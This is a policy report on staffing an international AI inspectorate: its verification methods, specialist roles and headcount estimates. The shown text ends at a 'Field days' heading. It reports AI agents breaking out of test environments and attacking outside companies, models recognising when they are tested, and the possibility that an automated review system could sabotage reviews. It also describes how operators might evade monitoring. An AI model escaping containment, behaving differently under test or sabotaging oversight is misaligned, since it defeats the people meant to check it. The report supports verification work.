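# Recruiting and Retaining Technical Experts for an International AI Inspectorate

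## What an international AI inspectorate would be, and why staffing it is a problem of its own

An international AI inspectorate would be a standing body whose staff check whether states and companies comply with an agreement on advanced AI, partly by visiting the sites where companies build and run it. Inspection is one part of verification, the process of establishing whether a party complies, which also uses declarations, satellite images, electricity records and tips from insiders. As of early December 2026, there is no such inspectorate and no agreement for it to check, but researchers have published several designs. Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari base theirs, in *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, on sixty years of arms control data, and they include staffing in the work still to do.

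The precedents come from weapons control. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, checks that states do not turn civilian nuclear material into weapons. Andersson Sundén and colleagues count about 3,000 IAEA verification activities a year at more than 1,300 facilities. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), in The Hague, uses about 100 international civil servants to enforce the Chemical Weapons Convention. The test-ban treaty organization (CTBTO) monitors for nuclear explosions through a worldwide network of 337 facilities. Two UN commissions, UNSCOM from 1991 and UNMOVIC from 1999, had to establish whether Iraq had given up its chemical and biological weapons and its long-range missiles.

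### What inspectors would check, and why instruments are not enough

An AI inspectorate would examine large training runs, data centers, stocks of AI chips and research inside companies. Much of its attention would go to frontier AI companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which train the most capable general models, and to their compute, meaning their specialized chips and the calculations those chips perform.

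How much an inspectorate has to check depends heavily on the agreement. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a US group that wants to halt work toward superintelligence (AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks), has proposed a demanding one. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would ban training runs that use more than 10²⁴ FLOP (arithmetic operations) and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP. Training DeepSeek-R1 or gpt-oss-120B, two models somewhat behind the frontier, took four to five times the upper limit. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored facility. Inside these facilities, monitors would check whether the chips were running existing models or training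 new ones. The agreement would also ban research that leads toward superintelligence, and would rely on interviews and whistleblowers to detect violations.

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes a much more limited scheme. Its International AI Agency would harmonize and monitor national rules, which would apply to training runs from 10²⁶ FLOP, a hundred times the other plan's threshold. Belfield estimated that only a few companies could manage a run of that size, and only once or twice a year. His agency would therefore watch a few very large companies, while the other plan's would watch everybody who owns half a million dollars' worth of chips, so the two would need staffs of very different sizes.

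Instruments could do much of this work. Belfield describes a scheme in which an auditor sends cryptographic challenges to randomly chosen chips. A chip that fails to answer in time may be busy with an unreported training run. The auditor learns nothing about the content of the calculation. People still have to inspect the site to confirm that no one has tampered with the chips or their security features and that the machines there match the usage reports. Scher and colleagues expect that inspectors will at first need continuing physical access to the chips, and that engineers can later build tamper-resistant mechanisms into the hardware, so that fewer inspections are needed. If they are right, demand for staff peaks at the start, when the inspectorate has had the least time to hire.

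An AI inspectorate needs people for their judgment as well as for physical access. Sarin has no civilian use, as Andersson Sundén and colleagues point out, but the same cluster of chips can train a medical model or a cyberweapon. Nuclear and chemical inspectors can often check whether a substance is present, while AI inspectors have to assess whether a capability is dangerous. To do that, they must interpret test results, notice what the testers left out, and estimate what a model might do with more training.

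Research is also harder to detect than a nuclear test. An underground nuclear explosion shakes the ground, so the CTBTO can rely heavily on sensors, but an idea for a better training algorithm leaves no such trace. Belfield concedes that his scheme loses much of its appeal if better algorithms, or training spread across many sites, make huge concentrations of chips unnecessary. The further AI development moves in that direction, the less the inspectorate can learn from counting chips, and the more it depends on staff who can read research code and interview the people who wrote it.

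### The political position in December 2026

On 13 October, after a run of incidents in which AI agents broke out of their test environments and attacked outside companies, scientists published an open letter asking for an international body to standardize ways of containing and aligning AI models and to record containment failures, which companies would have to report. dpa-AFX's *AI Experts Want AI Models Cut Off From Internet* reports 463 signatories from 34 countries, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. According to CNA's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI*, they also wanted independent oversight of frontier models and considered voluntary industry commitments insufficient. None of the recommendations that dpa-AFX quotes provides for site visits. A body of this kind would mostly hire people who write standards and analyze incidents, and it could be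 quite small.

Not everyone accepts the need for it. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, did not sign and blames the incidents mainly on poor engineering. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, told Reuters that the bloc's AI Act was enough to deal with rogue systems.

The British prime minister, Andy Burnham, went further on 30 November, when he read a parliamentary committee a passage from de Zoete and Burnikell's *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026). De Zoete and Burnikell direct the institute, the government body that tests advanced models in the UK. This report calls such bodies, including the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, "national AI institutes". In the passage, the directors judged, while "highly uncertain", that AI capabilities could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them.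 Burnham then set out principles for the G20, the group of large economies that Britain will chair in 2027. They included independent verification of AI development, according to the Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*.

Burnham wants the G20 to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety. One of the compact's four guardrails, set out in 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*, is that independent experts can check whether developers are managing the risks. Burnham also offered other countries the capabilities and expertise of the AI Security Institute. Governments rarely offer their existing technical staff to others, so anyone planning an inspectorate should take the offer seriously. The announcement leaves open who would employ the independent experts and contains no plan for a standing inspectorate.

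The compact is not close either. The G20 leaders meet in Miami on 14 and 15 December, and the institute is due to publish proposed international standards before then. Burnham hopes to close the deal at the Manchester summit on 27 and 28 November 2027, according to IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'*, but he has said that the world cannot wait that long. Politico, relayed in Greek by enikos.gr's *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI*, reports that Miami will probably have no separate session on AI and that few people know what form the compact would take. It also reports that some British officials envisage starting with standards that the companies would largely police themselves, followed later by a formal global agreement, which the US, China or both would probably resist.

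An international AI inspectorate would very likely face resistance from the United States. On 1 September, a White House official announced that the US would press G20 members not to create new AI oversight bodies (Stan, 2026, *US will ask the G20 not to build anything to govern AI*). The next day, G20 ministers approved a statement warning against overly strict rules for emerging technologies (RYT9, *G20 เห็นพ้องหลักการส่งเสริมนวัตกรรม AI*). In remarks from November, President Trump opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of superintelligence (VOA, *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*).

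His administration prefers voluntary commitments by companies. *US Tech Companies to Introduce AI Oversight Standards by 2027* (2026), a report by the Russian state outlet Sputnik that quotes the White House statement, describes the latest of these. On 3 December, Google, Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI, Meta and Nvidia committed to hire an outside auditor by the end of the month and to have minimum standards for internal controls in place by 31 January 2027. An auditor whom the company picks and pays is not an independent inspector, though the work will require many of the same skills.

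The US and China agreed in September to start a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which was to meet by November, according to Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, described its aims before the talks in Shenzhen. Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary* lists them as preventing misunderstandings, sharing good practice in testing models, keeping human judgment in control and setting up a direct channel for reporting serious incidents. They do not include inspection of one country's companies by the other. Bessent said after the talks that Trump and Xi Jinping had agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI, but VOA notes that no written statement from the talks included this.

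Judging by this record, a body with the right to enter American or Chinese AI companies looks unlikely in the next year or two, so a staffing plan for one drawn up now is a contingency plan. A smaller body that sets standards, collects incident reports and borrows staff from national institutes looks more plausible, and it could grow into an inspectorate if the politics changed quickly.

### A treaty body or mutual inspection

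Two designs would need quite different staffs. In one, a treaty creates an organization whose inspectors come from many countries and answer to it. In the other, the US and China send their own people to inspect each other's companies.

Andersson Sundén and colleagues favor a treaty body modeled on the OPCW, with monitoring modeled on the CTBTO's. A network would continuously watch power grids, chip exports and cloud computing, and inspectors would routinely visit the most important facilities and go wherever the network or a member state raised an alarm. Belfield would build his agency out of the existing national AI institutes in five phases, ending with trial inspections of data centers. Either way, the staff would be international civil servants. The body would hire and pay some of them directly. Others would be on secondment, meaning that a government lends them and either keeps them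 on its payroll or holds their jobs open.

Mutual inspection has a precedent in the 1987 treaty that banned intermediate-range nuclear missiles. For thirteen years, thirty Americans lived beside a missile factory in Votkinsk, Russia, and watched every truck that left the gate, while Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah. Arms controllers call this resident inspection because the inspectors stay permanently at a site instead of visiting it. The AI agreement proposed by Scher and colleagues goes part of the way toward this, since it specifically provides for the US and China each to verify the other's compliance independently.

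Stationing resident inspectors in whole companies would be much harder than posting them at a missile factory's gate. A missile has to leave by truck, but a trained model can be sent over a network, and a research result can leave in someone's head. The inspectors would have to work inside the company and follow its research, so guards and technicians could not do the job. They would be government employees on national pay, with security clearances and a working command of the other side's language, and their hosts would regard them as possible spies. Their conflicts of interest would differ too. An American inspector in a Chinese company might well have come from one of its American competitors, and might go back there with what he had learned.

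Andersson Sundén and colleagues examined who supplied the inspectors in a database of 99 compliance mechanisms from 33 treaties dated 1959 to 2015. The parties inspected each other in 95% of bilateral cases. An institution supplied the inspectors in 47.4% of multilateral cases, roughly ten times the bilateral rate. They read this as strong precedent for giving a multilateral AI treaty its own inspectors. The figures, which come from a two-day research sprint, support a slightly weaker conclusion, because more than half of the multilateral mechanisms did not use institutional inspectors. Their practical argument is stronger. Two states can manage mutual inspection, but hundreds of mutual inspections are hard to coordinate, and a neutral secretariat's findings are harder to dismiss as political.

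For a deal between the US and China alone, the same data point to mutual inspection. Whom to hire therefore depends largely on the number of parties, which nobody knows yet. An agreement like the one Scher and colleagues describe, with a technical body for the whole coalition and separate American and Chinese verification, would have to staff both from the same small pool of specialists.

### Bidding against the companies under inspection

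Andersson Sundén and colleagues write that arms control has recruited from fields where specialists had few private employers to choose from, whereas the AI industry would pay more to hire the people qualified to inspect it. By their rough figures, even the lower end of a senior frontier engineer's pay is nearly four times what a well-paid IAEA or OPCW inspector earns. The contrast is probably overdrawn for chemistry, since chemical companies hire chemists too. But neither the IAEA nor the OPCW has had to compete for recruits with an industry that pays this much for the same skills.

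Money is the most visible difficulty, but an inspectorate would also struggle to borrow experts from governments. Much of the critical knowledge about nuclear weapons was held inside governments, which could lend out their experts. Knowledge of how to train a frontier model, and how one might hide a training run, is mostly held inside companies. Governments have built up their own expertise only since 2023, in the national AI institutes, and few have any. Belfield (2024) lists ten countries and the EU's AI Office in the institutes' international network. Most states that might join a treaty would have nobody suitable to lend.

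An inspectorate would have to hire many of its staff from the companies it inspects, and would later lose many of them to those companies. This movement is called the revolving door. Recruits may still own shares in their old employer, be bound by secrecy agreements and have friends at the company. Turning them away would leave the inspectorate short of people who know where to look, but hiring them without safeguards would give any party that disliked a finding an easy way to attack it.

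Expertise also goes out of date faster in AI than in chemical weapons. Andersson Sundén and colleagues observe that the chemical weapons protocols of 1997 still largely hold because the weapons have not changed fundamentally, while AI capabilities change every 6 to 24 months. An inspector who left a frontier company three years ago may know methods that the company has since abandoned. The OPCW's seven-year limit on service already causes a brain drain, even though its field changes slowly.

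Auditors and national institutes are hiring from the same pool of experts. The six companies that promised to engage outside auditors by the end of December will need firms whose staff can examine a frontier model. The British government has put another £500 million into a package that covers frontier AI testing, cyber defense, and protection for schools, hospitals and councils. By the time a treaty creates an inspectorate, many of the people it would want to hire will be working for a national institute or an auditor, or will still be at the AI companies.

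## Working out which specialists the inspectorate needs

An inspectorate needs to know what its inspectors will do before it can write job descriptions. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a RAND working paper, divide the work into four questions. Did the company use its chips in the way it declared? Do its declared models, data and code comply with the rules? Did it run anything else in the data centers the inspectorate knows about? Does anybody have data centers it does not know about? At least eight methods help answer these questions, and no single profession could handle them all.

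Some verification methods are still experimental. Harack, Trager and colleagues conclude in *Verification for International AI Governance* that states could not verify compliance with rules on data-center computing today, but probably could after five years of serious effort. Until then, an inspectorate would depend on visits, documents and conversations. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates on-site inspection as usable now, but labor-intensive and unable to monitor a site continuously.

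### Eight methods and the skills they take

The simplest job is counting chips. A data center's operator hands over an inventory, and the inspector opens a random selection of servers, compares the serial numbers with the list and installs cameras so that nobody can remove chips unseen. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, judge that this could start immediately if governments let inspectors in. Krawec (2026), in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, suggests that the inventory should also cover memory, networking equipment and cooling systems. An inspector who knows data centers would then notice cooling for far more chips than the operator had listed, or a room missing from the plans.

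Finding out what a chip has computed is much harder. Some chips can sign a digital certificate that records the code and data behind a result, and a start-up check called secure boot can block any software that would skip the certificate. The inspector verifies the signature, confirms that the chip runs approved software and sends a random sample of chips to a laboratory. For this work, the inspectorate needs people who know how to break into hardware. According to Baker and colleagues, a graduate student with a laptop broke a certified Intel security component in 2020, and researchers found 55 vulnerabilities in comparable Intel and AMD technologies in 2024. Governments have far greater resources than a student, so the inspectorate could not simply trust the certificates.

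**Tapping data-center networks.** *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) describes a device for the cables that connect a data center to the outside world. The device first rewrites the spare fields in each data packet and evens out the timing, because an operator could hide messages in either. It then computes a hash, a short fingerprint of the data, and passes only the hash to the inspectorate, while the operator stores the data. Later, inspectors choose hashes at random, and the operator must send the matching data to a secure facility, where computers rerun the declared work and compare the results.

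If a fraction *p* of the records is false, *k* random checks catch at least one false record with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. With 3,200 checks, the inspectorate would have a 96% chance of exposing an operator who misreported one record in a thousand. The device does not prevent a secret calculation inside the building, but it makes the results hard to get out. The inspector has to understand fiber optics, internet protocols and hashing, and has to make sure that no cable bypasses the device.

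**Measuring power use.** Inspectors fit meters to the server racks, estimate from the readings how much calculation the chips performed, and subtract the work that the operator declared. Suppose a data center has 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips, and a tenth of one month's chip time, or 720,000 chip-hours, is unexplained. At half the chips' rated speed, that is enough for about 1.3 × 10²⁴ operations. This exceeds the cap that Scher and colleagues propose, so it could conceal an illegal run. It is only about 1% of Belfield's threshold, so inspectors under his scheme could probably ignore it. A lower cap therefore requires more skilled power engineers.

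An operator can also hide work by running a declared job more slowly than necessary and using the spare capacity for something else. To catch this, the inspectorate needs a machine-learning engineer who can judge how fast a competent team would have run the job. Baker and colleagues consider power meters and similar external sensors best suited to agreements that can tolerate a small amount of undeclared computing.

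**Reading training logs and code.** In the agreement that Scher and colleagues drafted, a company submits its code, its data and an estimate of the computation before any training run large enough to need approval. American and Chinese inspectors at the site check that the code uses only techniques from an approved list, and training may start only when both have approved it in writing. During training, inspectors can repeat randomly chosen parts of the run on chips they trust and check whether they get roughly the same model. Baker and colleagues warn that a company might fake records of training that never took place, so inspectors also have to look for implausible details. Large training runs usually suffer hardware failures, restarts and changes of settings, so an experienced engineer should be suspicious of a log without any of these.

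**Testing models.** Inspectors first confirm that they have the right model, for instance by comparing a hash of its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) with a hash of the version that customers use. They then test for dangerous abilities, such as helping to build weapons, and try extra training and better prompts to find out what the model can do at its best. Finding a model's best performance takes the most skill, because a weak result may only mean that the tester gave up too early. Scher (2026) writes in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* that models increasingly recognize when someone is testing them, and argues that test results can show a need for further investigation but cannot settle whether a party has complied.

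**Interviewing staff.** The Chemical Weapons Convention gives inspectors the right to interview people at a facility. AI inspectors would agree on a narrow list of topics with the host government, question employees separately, and compare their accounts with each other and with the logs. The interviewer needs an investigator's patience and technique, but also enough experience training models to ask why a team saved no copies of its model for a week. Inspectors would have many people to interview, since OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4 and Google DeepMind listed 1,254 to Gemini.

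**Tracing chip sales.** An inspector picks a serial number from a factory's production records, asks for the sales contract and shipping papers, and sends a colleague to check whether the chip is at its recorded location. Scher and colleagues would begin with the factories that make processors and high-bandwidth memory, a specialized component of AI chips, and then follow the chips through packaging, testing and server assembly. The work resembles a forensic audit. It is harder for chips that companies bought before the agreement, because nobody was tracking them.

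**Analyzing satellite images.** Analysts compare images of a site over time, including infrared images that show waste heat, and check them against electricity records and news reports. This method works for big sites. Scher and colleagues think intelligence services could probably track data centers down to the equivalent of about 10,000 H100 chips, but that finding a cluster of fewer than 100 may be quite difficult. For clusters too small to spot from above but larger than their agreement's 16-chip limit, the inspectorate would have to rely largely on auditors, tips and interviews.

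### The four core groups

**Machine-learning engineers** can judge whether a plausible record is true. Suppose a company declares that it used 4,000 chips throughout March to answer customers' questions. The signatures are valid, the hashes match and the meters show that the chips were busy. An engineer who has run models on the same hardware sees that the chips should have handled three times as much traffic, and asks what they did the rest of the time. Without that engineer, the inspectorate would certify the record. Some checks take only common sense about the business. Baker and colleagues give the example of a big AI company that claims to have spent $1 billion of compute on weather simulations.

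**Chip and data-center specialists** know where to put the instruments and how an operator might get around them. Scher and Thiergart suggest restricting the flow of data between groups of, say, 128 chips, so that each group can answer users' requests but cannot join a large training run. One extra cable could defeat this. An excellent programmer might not notice the cable, so an inspectorate without people who have built data centers could take accurate measurements but miss part of the facility. Chip factories also have to be inspected, which takes different engineers who know how the machines there work.

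**Cryptographers and hardware-security engineers** have to produce evidence that two governments will accept even though neither trusts the other. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) sets out the trade-offs between their tools. Zero-knowledge proofs, which show that a calculation is correct without revealing its contents, do not depend on trust in the hardware, but they take a lot of computation. Protected areas inside chips are fast, but their users have to trust the manufacturer. Rerunning parts of a training run takes little computation but gives only statistical assurance. The inspectorate needs staff who can choose among these tools and then look for weaknesses in their choice before a hostile government finds them.

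They also protect the host. Baker and colleagues point out that a network tap or power sensor could contain hidden functions for espionage or sabotage. Cankaya and colleagues therefore put an optical splitter on the line to the inspectorate, so the operator can check that only the agreed hashes leave the building. A host government that found an unexplained signal on that line would have a good reason to expel the inspectors.

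**Arms-control analysts** turn technical results into findings that states have to respond to. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) describes two Russian missiles, the SS-20 and the SS-25, that looked identical from the outside. The 1987 missile treaty banned only the SS-20. Verification of this kind relies on physical measurements that trained experts can independently check against objective standards. AI has no equivalent that experts everywhere would accept as conclusive.

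The host government can therefore reject good evidence of an illegal training run, without discussing its substance, if the engineers used a measurement that the treaty does not allow or cannot show who handled the log after they copied it. An analyst would have settled both points before the visit. Analysts also combine evidence. Krawec describes how the IAEA compares what a state reports, what inspectors find and what other sources show, and draws a conclusion about each state roughly once a year. This comparison matters even more for AI, where most single measurements are weak.

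The inspectorate should probably hire the analysts no later than the machine-learning engineers, because the rules on samples, access and margins of error have to be in place before the first inspection.

### Roles that proposals tend to omit

Scher and colleagues propose seven divisions for their technical body, including chip tracking, research controls, finance, and legal and compliance. None is specifically for investigations, languages or security, although the director-general could add others. Most other technical proposals describe devices in far more detail than staff.

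Investigators are the most important omission, because tips and interviews are among the few methods that need no new technology. Baker and colleagues suggest that employees should be able to see some of their employer's declarations in confidence and meet inspectors regularly in person. An employee who knows that a declaration is false could then tell an inspector at one of these meetings instead of seeking out the inspectorate, which might be dangerous. The inspectorate needs people who can run these meetings, protect sources and tell a violation from an honest mistake or a grudge, which engineers do not usually learn to do on the job.

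Supply-chain accountants would follow chips through dealers, shell companies and rental contracts, and check whether a company's spending on electricity and equipment fits the computing it declared. A chip specialist can identify a chip but might not notice a duplicate invoice.

Interpreters would need to know the technical vocabulary of AI in both languages. In a Chinese company, many messages and code comments would be in Chinese, and a mistranslated remark about an experiment could look like a confession. The host should not supply the interpreter for an interview in which an employee might accuse the host.

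Lawyers would determine what inspectors may ask for and what to do when a company refuses. Scher's proposals for research restrictions include search warrants from an international judge whom the host country has agreed to. Someone would have to draft the warrant applications and say whether the research in a particular case is banned.

Security officers would protect what the inspectorate learns. Scher and colleagues propose forbidding inspectors to take data or storage devices out of a training facility, and letting the inspectorate adapt its methods so that foreign inspectors have less physical access to sensitive sites. One leak of a company's code would give every other company a reason to shut the inspectors out. Security officers would also have to vet the inspectors, which will be awkward in an organization whose staff come from rival countries.

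### Inspecting a whole company

Whole-company inspection would replace most of the devices with people. In the version proposed for the United States and China, each country would send inspectors into the other's frontier AI companies. The inspectors could read internal messages, work logs, code and records of chip use, but could not change anything. They would also sit beside staff, ask them about their work and walk through the data centers. They would see roughly what the company's head of information security sees.

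On an ordinary day, an inspector might start with a list of the jobs that used the most compute overnight. The inspector picks a large one, reads the code and the team's messages about it, and goes to ask the team what it was for. If the agreement restricts the use of AI agents to develop new models, the inspector also checks how long the agents worked without supervision and whether one of them started a training run. For this work the inspectorate needs research engineers who can follow a conversation about an experiment and notice when an explanation makes no sense, and it has little need for cryptographers. It would also need more interpreters and security officers than a body that mostly reads meters.

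Proponents claim that this kind of inspection needs no new technology, because companies already record what their staff and chips do and could give inspectors access to those records. The claim is fairly convincing for a company that has agreed to inspection. A large training run occupies thousands of chips and many people for weeks, and an operator hiding one would have to falsify job records, messages and electricity data so that they all agreed. Resident inspection also has a civilian precedent, because the Nuclear Regulatory Commission has stationed inspectors at every American nuclear power plant since 1978. Scher and Thiergart argue that more access can often make up for immature technology.

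The claim is weaker for small experiments. Scher cites an estimate that about half of the algorithmic innovations behind two leading models took fewer than eight H100 chips to develop. A few researchers could do such work on a separate machine, and the company's logs would not show it. The logs also belong to the company, whose engineers know how to keep activity out of them. Whole-company inspection therefore still needs a few hardware-security engineers to check that the records are complete.

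It also does little about places that inspectors never enter. The proponents would compare chip manufacturers' production and sales records with the chips that companies declare, and would also check satellite images and electricity data. This should reveal a very large secret project. But Scher considers secret data centers the hardest problem in verifying a halt to research, and a government that runs a classified project is unlikely to invite a rival's inspectors to see it. On trade secrets, the proponents reply that governments can steal them anyway. That may be true, but officials who tolerate a risk of theft may still refuse to hand the same secrets to a rival's inspectors.

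### How much AI tools could do

No team could read all the messages, code and logs of a frontier company, so proponents of whole-company inspection expect AI systems to read them first and pass suspicious items to people. They suggest using either the company's own AI agents or outside systems that the inspectors trust. Scher also considers automated review one of the best ways to monitor declared companies. Besides being faster, an automated system can report that a piece of code breaks the rules without showing the code to a foreign inspector.

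Using the company's own agents seems unwise, since it would then be supplying its own reviewer. An outside system has problems too. Scher notes that it is hard to prove the review takes place every time it should, and that someone could trick the reviewing system or the system itself could sabotage the review. An inspectorate would need some of its best machine-learning and security engineers to continually attack its own tools.

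People would also have to check the items the system clears. By the formula used for the network tap, if 1% of cleared items are violations, a random sample of 300 has about a 95% chance of including at least one. Reading 300 items is manageable, but the check only works if the reader can recognize a violation. Much rarer violations would require much larger samples. AI triage therefore reduces the number of routine readers needed, but the inspectorate would still need experts.

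The IAEA offers a modest precedent. Krawec describes software that collects news reports, scientific papers and other public material twice a day, and an AI tool that ranks each item by relevance. Each analyst covers a set of countries and spends between five minutes and an hour a day confirming or discarding items and correcting their labels. The software saves a great deal of searching, but the analyst still makes the judgments. However, public articles are not written to deceive the software, while a company that breaks an agreement would try to deceive it.

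Hardware could also replace some inspectors. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* notes that checks built into chips would not depend on an auditor's capacity to oversee a growing number of AI uses. But the views of the experts it cites range from expecting production at scale within two years, for tens of millions of dollars, to thinking it impossible. A staffing plan should not assume that either extreme is right.

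Automation inside the companies may even increase the inspectorate's workload. Baker and colleagues expect AI to reduce the number of people who develop models, and with it the number of potential witnesses for inspectors to interview. Inspectors would also have more machine-written code to read.

### How the mix changes with the agreement

Enforcing a compute cap mainly means finding chips and accounting for their computing time. Chip and data-center specialists would therefore form the largest group, followed closely by supply-chain accountants. Cryptographers and hardware-security engineers would become more important as network taps and checks built into the hardware replaced site visits. The inspectorate would need fewer machine-learning engineers, but it would still need some to distinguish AI training from ordinary use.

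Mandatory model tests would make the inspectorate closely resemble a national AI institute. Machine-learning engineers who specialize in testing would be the largest group. They would need colleagues who know biology, chemistry and cyberattacks, since a general engineer cannot judge whether a model's advice on making a pathogen would work. Hardware-security engineers would confirm that the company had submitted the right model. The inspectorate would still need to do some compute inspection, because a company could otherwise avoid the tests by not declaring a model.

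A halt to automated AI research, meaning the use of AI systems to develop better ones, would be the hardest agreement to staff. Scher and colleagues consider it much easier to verify whether anyone is training a new model than whether an existing model is doing forbidden research. The research also needs relatively few chips. Whole-company inspection fits this agreement best, and the inspectorate would need research engineers who can read what AI agents are working on, investigators who can win employees' trust, and accountants who can trace small clusters.

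No inspectorate has yet worked under any of these agreements, so the weights in the table are rough estimates.

| Method | Who leads | Who supports | Compute cap | Mandatory model tests | Halt to automated AI research |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checking chips and their security functions | Chip and data-center specialists; hardware-security engineers | Security officers | High | Low | Medium |
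| Tapping networks | Cryptographers and hardware-security engineers | Data-center specialists | High | Low | Medium |
| Measuring power use | Chip and data-center specialists | Machine-learning engineers | High | Low | Medium |
| Reading logs and code | Machine-learning engineers | Interpreters; security officers | Medium | Medium | High |
| Testing models | Machine-learning engineers | Hardware-security engineers; weapons and cyber experts | Low | High | Medium |
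| Interviewing staff | Investigators | Machine-learning engineers; interpreters; lawyers | Medium | Medium | High |
| Tracing chip sales | Supply-chain accountants | Chip specialists; lawyers | High | Low | High |
| Analyzing satellite images | Arms-control analysts | Data-center specialists | High | Low | Medium |
| **Largest group on the staff** | | | Chip and data-center specialists | Machine-learning engineers who test models | Research engineers, then investigators |

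## Estimating how many people it needs

No published proposal appears to give a headcount for an AI inspectorate. Andersson Sundén and colleagues leave staffing to later work. Scher and colleagues expect inspections to fall over time, but the starting number can't be worked out from that. A planner therefore has to estimate the headcount from the number of sites, how often inspectors visit them and how long they stay. The IAEA publishes enough about its own inspections to check whether the estimate is reasonable.

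### What the existing inspectorates manage with

In 2023, the IAEA had 1,367 nuclear facilities and other locations under safeguards, the agency's checks on civilian nuclear material. Its staff carried out 3,136 verifications and spent 14,302 days in the field. That averages 2.3 verifications and about 10.5 days per site, or 4.6 days per verification. The workload has hardly changed since. Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026) gives nearly 3,000 verifications for 2025.

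The average covers inspections of very different sizes. According to an older IAEA account, an inspection takes four to ten hours at a nuclear power plant and about a week at a fuel fabrication plant. Checking the full inventory of a large facility can occupy up to ten inspectors for 7 to 14 days, or up to 140 person-days (one person-day is one inspector working for one day).

Most of the IAEA's safeguards staff are not inspectors. According to a recent IAEA brochure, "over 275" of the almost 850 people are inspectors, so there are about two other staff members for every inspector. The others analyze samples and satellite images, maintain the instruments, run the computer systems and work out how to inspect new kinds of facility. The two-to-one ratio understates the support, because 25 outside laboratories, run by member states and the European Commission, also analyze samples for the agency.

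A global treaty body can operate with far fewer inspectors than the IAEA has. The OPCW has about 100, not counting analysts and support staff.

Better instruments have not reduced the time IAEA inspectors spend in the field. In 2015, the IAEA had 1,286 sites to cover and spent 13,248 days at them. By 2023, the number of sites had risen by 6% and the number of days by 8%. The safeguards staff shrank from more than 900, a figure the IAEA published with its 2018 data, to 848 in 2023. That year the agency had 1,376 cameras in nuclear facilities and received data remotely from 165 of them. The instruments have probably helped a smaller staff cover more sites, but inspectors still have to travel about as much as before. An AI inspectorate that expects network taps and power meters to replace most visits would be counting on something the IAEA has not achieved in almost seventy years.

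### The formula and a worked example

The number of visiting inspectors depends on five quantities:

visiting inspectors = (sites × visits a year × team size × days per visit) ÷ field days per inspector

The part in brackets is the year's work in person-days. Field days are the days one inspector has left each year for site work after leave, training and office work.

Resident inspectors need a separate calculation because they do not travel between sites. The number needed is the number of sites, times the posts at each site, times an allowance for absence. An allowance of 1.2, or six people for every five posts, is about right for posts staffed only during office hours, because a year has about 260 weekdays and someone who misses 40 of them for leave, sickness or training covers 220.

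The figures below are an illustration. They come from no proposal, and a negotiator could reasonably change every one of them.

| Part of the work | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Resident inspectors at AI companies | 10 company sites × 8 posts × 1.2 | 96 people |
| Visits to data centers | 100 sites × 4 visits × 4 people × 5 days | 8,000 person-days |
| Visits to chip suppliers | 40 sites × 2 visits × 3 people × 5 days | 1,200 person-days |
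| Visiting inspectors | 9,200 person-days ÷ 100 field days | 92 people |
| **All inspectors** | 96 + 92 | **188 people** |

The inspectorate would also need analysts and support staff. The 188 inspectors are nearly twice as many as the OPCW has and about two-thirds of the IAEA's core group, although the IAEA covers nine times as many sites. The illustration needs far more inspectors per site because it allows 80 person-days a year for each data center, while the IAEA spends about 10 days on an average site.

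Some of that difference is justified. The IAEA's total includes hundreds of minor locations that hold little nuclear material. Sealed uranium also stays as it was until somebody breaks the seal, whereas a chip can switch from answering customers' questions to training a model within minutes. The IAEA also spends fewer inspection days in states where it has concluded that all nuclear material remains in peaceful use, as it did for 75 states in 2024. A new inspectorate would have no such record and would have to treat every party with the same suspicion. Still, eight times the effort is a guess. If data centers and chip suppliers needed only the IAEA's average, 15 visiting inspectors could cover them and the total would fall to 111.

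### Resident posts

The ten companies take up half the staff in the illustration, so the number of posts at each company matters as much as the whole program of visits. Eight posts per company is low compared with the thirty Americans at the Votkinsk missile factory. Thirty posts at each of the ten companies would take 360 people instead of 96. But the inspectors at Votkinsk were watching a gate, and inspectors who can read a company's logs do not need someone at every entrance.

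The number of inspectors also depends on the hours they must cover, because training runs and AI agents continue overnight. A week has 168 hours, so covering one post day and night takes 4.2 people working 40-hour weeks, or five with the allowance for absence. If two of the eight posts at each company had to be covered around the clock, the ten companies would need about 170 residents. The inspectorate could avoid most of the extra staffing by checking the night's records the next morning, provided that the company cannot alter them before then.

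Data centers might also need resident inspectors. Scher and colleagues want continuing access to chips at first. Suppose this means one American and one Chinese inspector at every monitored data center during working hours. For 100 data centers, that makes 100 × 2 × 1.2 = 240 residents, three times the 80 inspectors who could make the quarterly visits. Hardware that made continuing access unnecessary would therefore save more staff than shortening the visits would.

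### Field days

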